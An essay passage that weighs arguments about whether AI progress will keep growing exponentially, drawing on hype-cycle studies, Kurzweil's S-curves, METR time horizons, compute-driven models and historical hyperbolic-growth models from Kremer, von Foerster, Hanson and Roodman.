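Studies that compared Gartner's hype cycle chart with real technologies have mostly been critical. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined 46 technologies in Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they also counted news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's approach and recommended building it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir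 and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies. Martin Steinert worked on both papers, so they aren't fully independent. But Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025), in *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, reviewed the literature and also reported flaws in the method and in how Gartner gathers its information. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) followed internet telephone calls, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that patterns of hype vary a lot.

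Other studies are more favourable to the hype cycle. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study of 151 emerging technologies, most of which went through all five stages of the cycle before they gained wide acceptance. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, describe an analysis of several thousand expectations expressed about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. It found signs of a hype cycle for all three fuels it covered.

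Some of this disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. Shi and Herniman point out that the chart's vertical axis has stood for both expectations and visibility, and that most of the empirical work looks for hype in patents, media coverage or searches. It is fairly easy to find a burst of news stories followed by a quiet spell, but much harder to show that recovery usually follows, because that requires tracking the technologies that never recovered. Gartner's charts can't settle the question by themselves, because they assume the curve and Gartner's analysts use their judgement to place each technology on it.

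The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed 20 years of hype cycle charts. The first, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which became so common that people stopped noticing it, and emergent computing, which the public has forgotten. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) also gives his example of speech recognition, which looked almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature. According to the summary in *Worth Reading* (2020), he concluded that many technologies die and that others make progress unnoticed.

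David Gerard, a critic of the hype cycle, complains that it lets people promoting a failed technology treat its eventual success as inevitable. They can describe any collapse in interest as the trough, with the slope of enlightenment still to come. Mullany's examples support his complaint. In a slump, speech recognition and emergent computing would have sat at the same point on the chart, and nobody could have told from the curve which one would recover.

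## The case for extrapolating exponential trends

Speech recognition took decades longer than people expected in 1995, but the chips it ran on improved about as fast as their makers had predicted. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. Moore's law describes this trend without explaining it, but the industry planned around it for decades. People who extrapolate AI trends think we should plan around those trends in the same way.

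### One S-curve after another

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) described Moore's law as an S-curve and expected it to end by 2019, but he did not expect computing to slow down when it did. He plotted speed per $1,000 for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology had limits, but speed per $1,000 kept improving through all five.

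A chain like this can grow exponentially even if each technology in it follows an S-curve. Suppose each technology multiplies performance by M before it levels off, and a successor takes over every T years. In the long run, the chain grows at a rate of ln(M)/T. If M is 10 and T is ten years, performance grows by 26% a year. To sustain that rate, successors have to keep arriving on time, and each has to *multiply* performance by as much as the last one did. If each successor only adds the same amount, the chain grows linearly. If successors take longer to arrive, the doubling time lengthens. The chain behind the airspeed record ended because nobody paid for the next technology.

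Kurzweil expected more links in computing because better computers help engineers design better computers. In his model, computing power per dollar (V) is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers (W), and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. That gives dW/dt = kW, the equation for exponential growth. He used the same feedback to answer the objection that growth must exhaust some resource, as rabbits in a new habitat exhaust a fixed supply of food. He argued that each generation of technology supplies tools for the next. He thought the physical limits on computation would not matter for another century or more.

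In the model, discoveries never get harder. If knowledge accumulated in proportion to the square root of V instead, W would grow only as the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last. Ayres's figures for tyre cord and petrol refining show returns falling in this way, so the feedback alone doesn't guarantee exponential growth.

Kurzweil also thought the growth rate was rising. In his data, performance per dollar doubled every three years before 1950 and about every year by 2001. The formula he fitted implies that it should now be growing about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth for AI chips at 1.49-fold a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. That series is short and covers one kind of chip, but it is more consistent with continued exponential growth than with a rising growth rate. The chips are also still integrated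 circuits, Kurzweil's fifth technology, a quarter of a century after he named candidates for the sixth.

### Testing the method on other technologies

Computing could be a lucky example. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies. They made forecasts from past dates using only the data available by then, and assumed that each cost would keep changing at its past average percentage rate. In their model the logarithm of cost is a random walk with drift, which means it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate.

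Trends sometimes broke, but the breaks weren't large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. The trends differed greatly between technologies. Adjusted for inflation, the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Coal prices had no long-term trend over 150 years, and nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. Extrapolation worked by extending each technology's own past trend, so it predicted rapid progress only where progress had already been rapid.

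The random walk also shows how a short record limits a forecast. In its simplest form, with m years of data and yearly shocks of variance K², the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is K²(τ + τ²/m). The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in the estimated drift. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. For a trend in AI that began in 2019, that point is about seven years out, and beyond it the error in the drift contributes more than future shocks.

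Farmer and Lafond's results look better for exponentials than those of Sood and colleagues, who found that forecasts of no change were more accurate than an exponential over five years. But Sood and colleagues were forecasting the performance of the best product on sale, which changes in jumps, while Farmer and Lafond forecast costs and always started from the latest value.

### Schrittwieser's argument

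Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic who had worked on AlphaGo and its successors at DeepMind, applied this way of thinking to AI in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025). Commentators were then talking about a bubble and a plateau, and he replied with two sets of measurements, METR's time horizons and OpenAI's GDPval, which compares AI systems' work with that of professionals in many occupations. Both showed steady improvement up to the newest models. He argued that after years of such progress, a sudden stop would be extremely surprising.

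He predicted that AI systems would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, that at least one would match experts across many industries by the end of that year, and that they would frequently outperform experts by the end of 2027. To meet the first forecast, the time horizon had to double just under twice from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, or about once every six months. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours ahead of schedule, with a horizon that METR estimated at about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. Cotra then guessed that, if it was still possible to measure horizons on similar software tasks, they would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026.

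Schrittwieser compared talk of a plateau with early 2020. Long after the trends made a pandemic obvious, he said, commentators "kept treating it as a remote possibility" (PPC Land, *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*). *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* uses the same example, from a time when only 300 people outside China had caught the virus.

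The comparison supports him less than it seems to. An epidemic is a standard example of an S-curve, and extrapolating this one was safe because everybody knew roughly how many people the virus could infect. With 300 cases among billions of people, it couldn't run out of them for many doublings. Nobody knows how many doublings AI has left. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* also points out that two doublings a year make a factor of a million in a decade. Starting from 12 hours, that would be a task of about 6,000 working years, and "the length of task a person could do" doesn't mean much at that scale.

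Extrapolators do have evidence that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of an exponential series and asked them to continue it by intuition. Often two-thirds of the answers were below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. Kurzweil thinks people make this mistake because a short stretch of an exponential looks straight, and he uses the mistake to explain the second half of Amara's law. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, suggests remembering that ten doublings make a factor of about a thousand, and writing predictions down so that the wrong ones are harder to forget. The bias is a reason to do the arithmetic instead of trusting intuition, but it doesn't show whether AI will keep growing exponentially.

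### A default rule for an unexplained trend

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander tries to supply the missing number of doublings. He starts with people who predicted a plateau too early, including forecasters of birth rates and solar power and, in AI, Ge and colleagues. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that stayed on the exponential trend the same day Ge and colleagues' paper appeared. Alexander then argues that if nobody understands what drives a trend, we should apply Lindy's law and expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

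He illustrates it with geysers. A visitor who knows only that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago would be amazed to see it erupt in the next hour. If the visitor knew instead that it had erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour would seem likely.

The rule follows from one assumption, that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. The fraction of its life already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend has lasted t years, it will last more than s further years only if that fraction is below t/(t + s), so

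chance of lasting more than s further years = t/(t + s)

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote in May 2026. Its chance of lasting another two years is 7/9, or 78%.

That 22% depends on the distribution. The rule belongs to the Pareto family, in which a trend that has lasted t years has a (t/(t + s))^a chance of lasting s more, and it sets a to 1. Alexander says the trend should continue for seven more years "on average", but when a is 1, seven years is the median and the average is infinite. The average is seven years if a is 2, but then the chance of the trend ending within two years rises to 40% and the median remaining life falls to about three years. Alexander admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

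The starting date matters more. The table applies his version of the rule, as of May 2026, to several dates that someone could defend.

| Start of the trend | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900, the start of Kurzweil's computing curve | 2% | 4% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 18% | 36% |
| 2019, his "scaling era" | 22% | 42% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning models | 55% | 75% |

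The last date is a reasonable one to use because Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. Someone who regards this as a new trend should expect it to change soon. But a trend can also end by speeding up, as the earlier one did, so none of these percentages is the chance of a plateau.

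Knowing the causes can give us reason to reject the rule. For example, the rule gives a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180, and nobody believes that, because we know how people age. Alexander accepts this and says the best method is to understand the process. The rule is his answer to people who dismiss the detailed models of AI progress without offering one of their own.

In that role, it is a good argument against confident claims that AI is about to level off. It also counts against confident long-range extrapolation, since it implies a 59% chance that a seven-year-old trend will change within ten years.

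### What drives the trend

A steady trend over time may really be a trend in cumulative production. In many industries, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern called Wright's law. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) points out that Wright's law gives the same curve as Moore's law for as long as cumulative production grows exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on time and forecasts based on production usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, though those based on production were slightly more accurate. When production slows, Wright's law predicts that improvement will slow too, but Moore's law doesn't.

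Many extrapolators hold something like Wright's view of AI. They think capability rises because developers use exponentially more computing power (compute) and keep finding ways to get more from it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this into equations. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve A by running experiments, which use compute E:

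dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

A positive β means that each percentage gain gets harder as A rises. Dividing by A shows that efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. Its growth rate therefore settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute. Since horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that Y is a power of AC, say (AC)^γ. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g,

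growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β)g

In this model, if compute growth halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

They checked the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within the families, or 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't consider the test decisive. They also assume that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress, so their model excludes the possibility of AI speeding up its own development through software alone.

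The table gives recent growth rates for the inputs. The spending figures come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* and the software estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The rest are from *Trends in AI*.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× (about 6× in 2023) |
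| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |
| Software efficiency in training | about 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |

Multiplying growth in cost by growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, almost exactly the growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth comes from spending more money and a quarter from better chips.

The software figure is the least certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running models at a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate concerns training, and much of it may come from better data, or from a few inventions that improve efficiency more when developers use more compute. In one set of experiments, replacing an older network design with the transformer made training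 6 times more efficient at a small scale and 26 times more efficient at a scale 30 times larger. If most software progress comes from such inventions, it will slow when growth in compute slows. But capability also improved in a recent year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data.

### When the inputs might slow

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by the end of the decade. The estimates are shown here as multiples of GPT-4's training compute.

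| Limit | Largest training run, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Power, from a network of US data centres | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip manufacturing | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 150,000 to 5 million |

It concluded that a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's was likely to be feasible, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also expected the main inputs to keep growing exponentially until 2030, unless investors lost confidence, governments regulated tightly or supplies of chips or energy fell short. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* is less optimistic about data. It considers the supply of text plausibly too small for the compute of 2026 and likely far too small for that of 2028 to 2030, so developers will need other kinds of data or AI-generated material.

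By 2026, money and the supply of chips looked more pressing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI had only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so their compute could grow faster than the world's. If they quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, a 20% share would become 80% in about five years. If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the current pace of chip sales, they would reach 80% in three. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the chip industry.

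Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic alone was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter. If Anthropic's spending quadrupled every year for four more years, it would reach about $10 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of today's world output. The t/(t + s) rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 64% chance of lasting four more years, but this trend's chance should be much lower because of its cost, unless AI makes the economy grow far faster.

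A shortage of compute for running models, rather than training them, may have already begun. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand was growing about tenfold, though its demand figures were rough.

Predictions that inputs will slow down can be premature too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the result. A company can rent a few thousand chips within days, but a new data centre takes a year or two and a new chip factory four or five. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. OpenAI's compute spending was then growing 2.2-fold a year and has since grown about threefold a year, so the slowdown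 hasn't reached OpenAI yet.

The causal argument for extrapolation can thus predict a slowdown, as S-curve advocates do. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% success the delay is seven years. The two camps still disagree about what follows the slowdown, since an S-curve levels off at a ceiling and this model has none. If spending stopped growing and compute rose only as fast as chips improved, it would grow 1.49-fold a year instead of fivefold. Using training compute as a stand-in for all research compute, the model implies that the time horizon would then grow at about a quarter of its earlier rate, doubling every 28 months instead of every seven. Even if compute stopped growing, algorithms in the model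 would keep improving without limit, though each doubling would take longer than the one before.

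## The case that long-run growth has been faster than exponential

An exponential forecast assumes a constant growth rate, but the world economy's growth rate has changed over thousands of years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If it had always doubled every 19 years, the whole world's output in about 1144 would have been one dollar. Growth must have been far slower in the past, and some researchers think it has sped up in a regular way, with a larger economy growing at a faster rate. In the equation for hyperbolic growth, dy/dt = ky^(1+e), this means e is above zero. On this view, people who extrapolate exponentials are too cautious.

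### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He started from the fact that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people will use it or a million. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

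In Kremer's simplest model, output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land. Adding people to the same land raises output less than proportionally, so income per person is A/p^(1−α), where 1 − α is land's share of output. Like Malthus, Kremer assumed that population rises when income is above a subsistence level and falls when it is below. Better technology therefore increases the population rather than income per person. If land's share is a third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

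Technology in turn improves at a rate of gp, where g is each person's research productivity. Combining the two steps gives

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. Multiplying both sides by p gives a hyperbolic equation with e equal to 1.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The table shows his growth rates for four periods, with the doubling times they imply.

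| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | under 0.00073% | over 90,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1960s | 2.0% | 34 years |

Across all 37 periods in his data, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. He also estimated which power of population best predicted its growth rate. The estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, whereas exponential growth would have given a power of zero.

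### Regions cut off by the sea

Population and its growth rate both rose over time, so something else that changed over time could have caused the acceleration. Kremer therefore also compared regions. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded land bridges and separated several populations almost completely. His model predicts that technology would develop faster in the regions with more land, which could support more people from the start.

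| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Technology around 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | the most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | hunting and gathering |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | no boomerangs, spear-throwers or bone tools |

On the still smaller Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. All five cases rank in the same order by technology as by land area. Kremer calculated that the chance of this would be 1 in 120 if size made no difference.

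Those odds treat every ranking as equally likely, but the regions differed in more than size. Over half of Australia is desert, as Kremer notes, and a larger landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also fits the actual population densities less well than it fits their ranking. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's density, it predicted about a sixth of the real density in the Americas. It also required population to affect growth about six times as strongly as in his world data. The comparison is decent evidence that more people produce more ideas, but weak evidence for the exact shape of the growth curve.

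### Infinity on Friday the 13th

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, had fitted a similar curve in *Doomsday* (1960). They accepted that the logistic curve works for fruit flies in milk bottles, where each additional fly is a competitor, but argued that people are different because they can communicate. A human population can act like a single player in a game against nature, and extra members may make that player stronger. The population's growth rate should then rise with its size.

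They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was about 7%. When t reaches 2026.87 the denominator is zero and the population is infinite. That date is 13 November 2026, a Friday, with a margin of error of five and a half years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
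|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

The absurd doomsday forecast underestimated population for more than thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that the actual population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The break from the formula was visible in the growth rate more than a decade before it was visible in the population total. Population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula implied 1.6%. Both figures were about 1.9% in the 1970s, but in the 1980s the actual rate was 1.8% and the formula's was 2.4%.

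The date on which the formula predicted an infinite population passed last month, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The formula had fitted two thousand years of data, but it broke down within forty years of publication and had been badly wrong for two decades by the time the date arrived. An infinite population was never possible, but the formula's failure is still a warning to anyone who relies on a good fit. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so they thought they could predict it to within about ten.

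The prediction for that date failed because more ideas stopped leading to faster population growth. This doesn't refute Kremer's claim that more people produce more ideas. It also doesn't settle what happens to economic output, which can keep growing after population stops growing.

### How the loop broke

The demographic transition is the fall in death rates, and then in birth rates, as countries develop. Kremer's fuller model includes the fall in births, so he expected population growth to slow. People can have only so many children, so once technology improves fast enough, population can't keep up and income per person rises. At low incomes, a bit more money means more surviving children, but at high incomes people have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and they invest more in each child's education.

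Roodman reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Extra output now mostly makes people richer instead of more numerous, so it no longer increases the supply of inventors in the way Kremer's simple model requires.

The break affects technology as well as population. Kremer discusses a version of the research equation by the economist Charles Jones,

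dA/dt = gpA^φ

where φ is below 1, so each further percentage gain in technology takes more research. If population grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at n/(1 − φ). Steady population growth then produces exponential progress, and a constant population produces progress that keeps slowing in percentage terms. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the demographic transition to reconcile 10,000 years of acceleration with 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies.

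This is also why long-run history matters to forecasts of AI. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, output could once again pay for more researchers, this time through chips and data centres, and their work would raise output further. Evidence on whether AI has begun to do this has to come from AI laboratories, because population figures don't measure it.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that growth accelerated in jumps. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes world output since two million BC as a combination of three exponentials, which he calls modes. Output doubled roughly every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he added that the industrial transition was unfinished and that the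 doubling time was slowly falling toward about six years.

Growth is exponential within each mode but faster than exponential across the whole sequence of modes. The switch to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the switch to industry, once complete, would make it about 150 times faster again. Another jump of either size would cut a six-year doubling time to between nine and fifteen days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicts that within a century or so the economy will switch to doubling every month or faster, and that the switch will take less than five years.

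Two past transitions are a very small sample for predicting a third. The current growth mode also isn't behaving as Hanson expected, since the latest doubling took 19 years and there is little sign that the doubling time is falling toward six years.

### Adding chance to the hyperbola

David Roodman, who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether such jumps could be random variation around a smooth hyperbola. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), borrows mathematics that financial economists use for share prices. Informally, his equation is

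growth rate of y = sy^B + δ + random shock

where y is world output, s and δ are constants and B plays the role of e. A plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, which then changes how fast it grows afterwards.

The model gives a B of 0.55 when fitted to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, so an economy ten times larger tends to grow about three and a half times faster. Roodman simulated thousands of futures starting from 2019, and output became infinite in almost all of them. The median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. Other choices of data moved the median to 2041 or 2060. Using population instead of output moved it to 2175, because population growth has slowed so much.

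Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow enormously or collapse, not as a literal forecast. In one variant of the model, growth depletes natural resources faster than they recover, and output crashes after rising explosively.

To test whether the industrial revolution could be chance variation, Roodman fitted the model for each date only to earlier data and simulated forward. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. Since 1990, it has always been at a low percentile. Such runs shouldn't occur if the shocks are independent, so the smooth hyperbola doesn't fully describe either the industrial acceleration or the recent slowdown. Roodman says it is hard to know whether the slowdown is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause."

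Roodman's own figures make it harder to believe that the slowdown is only a pause. A hyperbola with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth had averaged 3.7% a year since 2000. The predicted date has also moved. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median was 2031, so nineteen more years of data pushed it back by sixteen years. An older series from DeLong (1998), also stopped at 2000, gave a median of 2022. If growth had stopped accelerating, the predicted date would keep receding like this, by close to a year every year.

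### Guesswork about the ancient world

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the evidence on growth before the industrial revolution and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. He traced Kremer's estimates for the period between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. The better-grounded archaeological series were at least weakly in tension with the hyperbola. Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up greatly in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a hyperbolic trend does.

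In a reply to Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano conceded much of the point about data. He wrote that the apparent acceleration between the ancient and medieval periods could vanish if the population estimate for AD 1 were wrong by a factor of 1.5. Kremer's figures support this. He puts world population at 170 million in AD 1, which implies growth of 0.037% a year over the previous ten thousand years and 0.061% over the next fifteen hundred. If the true figure was 255 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, which means growth slowed.

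Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration. A model with separate jumps has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Growth also clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are more reliable, and three constant growth rates fit that acceleration badly. *A note on historical economic growth*, which discusses this exchange, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

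Roodman's estimate doesn't depend much on the exact size of the ancient economy. When he shrank the earliest figures to about a third, with smaller cuts for later dates, the median date of the explosion moved only from 2047 to 2050. Raising them in the same way moved it to 2043. But each check shifts all the early figures in the same direction and still fits a hyperbola, so neither tests whether a hyperbola was the right curve to fit.

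For forecasting, the number of jumps matters more than whether growth followed a smooth curve or came in jumps. Roodman points out that if Hanson's jumps continued, they too would lead to infinite output at a finite date. Garfinkel's single transition, which the ancient data are too poor to rule out, gives no reason to expect another.

### Two centuries of steady growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and the trend has changed very little. The best data we have on a leading economy therefore look exponential. World output has grown faster than that, partly because poorer countries have been catching up, which they can't do indefinitely. Roodman says an ordinary forecast based on this reasoning would put world growth at 2.5% a year or less later this century.

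He replies that economists have no good explanation for the steadiness. In the standard growth model, technology improves at a constant rate because the economist assumes it does. If output can pay for better technology as well as for more workers and machines, growth normally accelerates. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Investment then doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36.

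Growth can keep accelerating even if ideas get harder to find, because a growing economy spends more on research. This is a useful reply to S-curve arguments like the one about tyre cord, where falling returns to research seem to guarantee a slowdown.

Growth has been steady even though no one has fully explained why. Steady population growth can't simply be the cause, since American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Several trends may have happened to offset one another, and they could stop doing so. Until they do, two centuries of good measurements should count for more in a forecast of the next few decades than a curve that depends on guesses about the Bronze Age. But those measurements cover only a world in which people did the research, and AI might change that.

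### A hyperbola with a ceiling

Even truly hyperbolic growth can be the lower part of an S-curve. Ord expects some kind of limit, but thinks the capability of self-improving AI could still rise enormously before reaching it. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) likewise expect frictions in a finite system to slow hyperbolic growth long before the date when it would become infinite. They say nobody knows when AI research would slow in this way.

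Adding a ceiling K to Kremer's equation shows how little warning there might be:

dp/dt = kp²(1 − p/K)

Here the percentage growth rate rises until p is half of K and then falls, whereas on an ordinary logistic curve it falls from the start. The percentage growth rate can therefore still be rising when the quantity has only about one doubling left.

World population did something similar, although the equation wouldn't have predicted its ceiling. The growth rate peaked in 1968, when there were about 3.5 billion people, which implies a ceiling of 7 billion. The population passed that in 2011 and is still growing.

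This history refutes one common form of the S-curve argument, that growth must slow as it uses up a fixed resource. People kept raising Verhulst's K, the number of people a country could support, by inventing better ways to grow food, and for a long time they raised it faster as their numbers grew. A logistic curve with a permanent ceiling, fitted to world population up to 1700, would have underestimated later population by billions.

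A sceptic who says only that AI progress will slow *eventually* can accept all this, because human population growth did slow. The evidence also concerns population and output over centuries, and gives no reason to expect METR's time horizons to keep doubling for another five years. It does support the claim that if more output leads to more and better researchers, and they raise output by enough, growth can accelerate for as long as that loop holds. The loop between ideas and population held for a very long time, then broke down within a few decades while food production was still rising.

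## Whether early data can show which curve applies

World population growth accelerated until the 1960s, and no one could have predicted from the earlier totals when that would stop. Anyone forecasting AI today may be in the same position, with data that end before growth slows. Whether such data show any sign of a ceiling is partly a mathematical question, and for the logistic curve it has an exact answer.

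### How far a logistic falls below its exponential

A logistic curve with ceiling K, growth rate r and inflection point t₀ has the formula

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before t₀ the exponential term in the denominator is enormous and the 1 hardly matters, so y is almost exactly Ke^(r(t − t₀)). Call this exponential E. Dividing one by the other gives

y/E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − y/K

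The curve therefore falls below the exponential it began as by exactly y/K, the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, whatever the ceiling is. Its proportional growth rate, r(1 − y/K), has fallen by the same fraction. The table applies this to a quantity that starts out doubling every seven months, as METR's time horizon did.

| Share of ceiling reached (and gap below the exponential) | Current doubling time | Time left before the inflection point |
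|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 months | 46 months |
| 5% | 7.4 months | 30 months |
| 10% | 7.8 months | 22 months |
| 20% | 8.8 months | 14 months |
| 50% | 14 months | none |

With less than two years to go, the doubling time has lengthened by about three weeks.

In practice the gap is even harder to see, because nobody knows the original exponential. A forecaster has to fit one to the same data, and a slightly lower growth rate hides much of the bend. If the data run evenly from 0.1% to 10% of the ceiling, the best-fitting exponential misses the last point by about 4% and most of the others by less than 2%. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. One measurement that uncertain couldn't reveal even the twofold gap at the inflection point.

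The early data do pin down r and the starting level of the exponential, A = Ke^(−rt₀). Rearranging gives

t₀ = ln(K/A)/r

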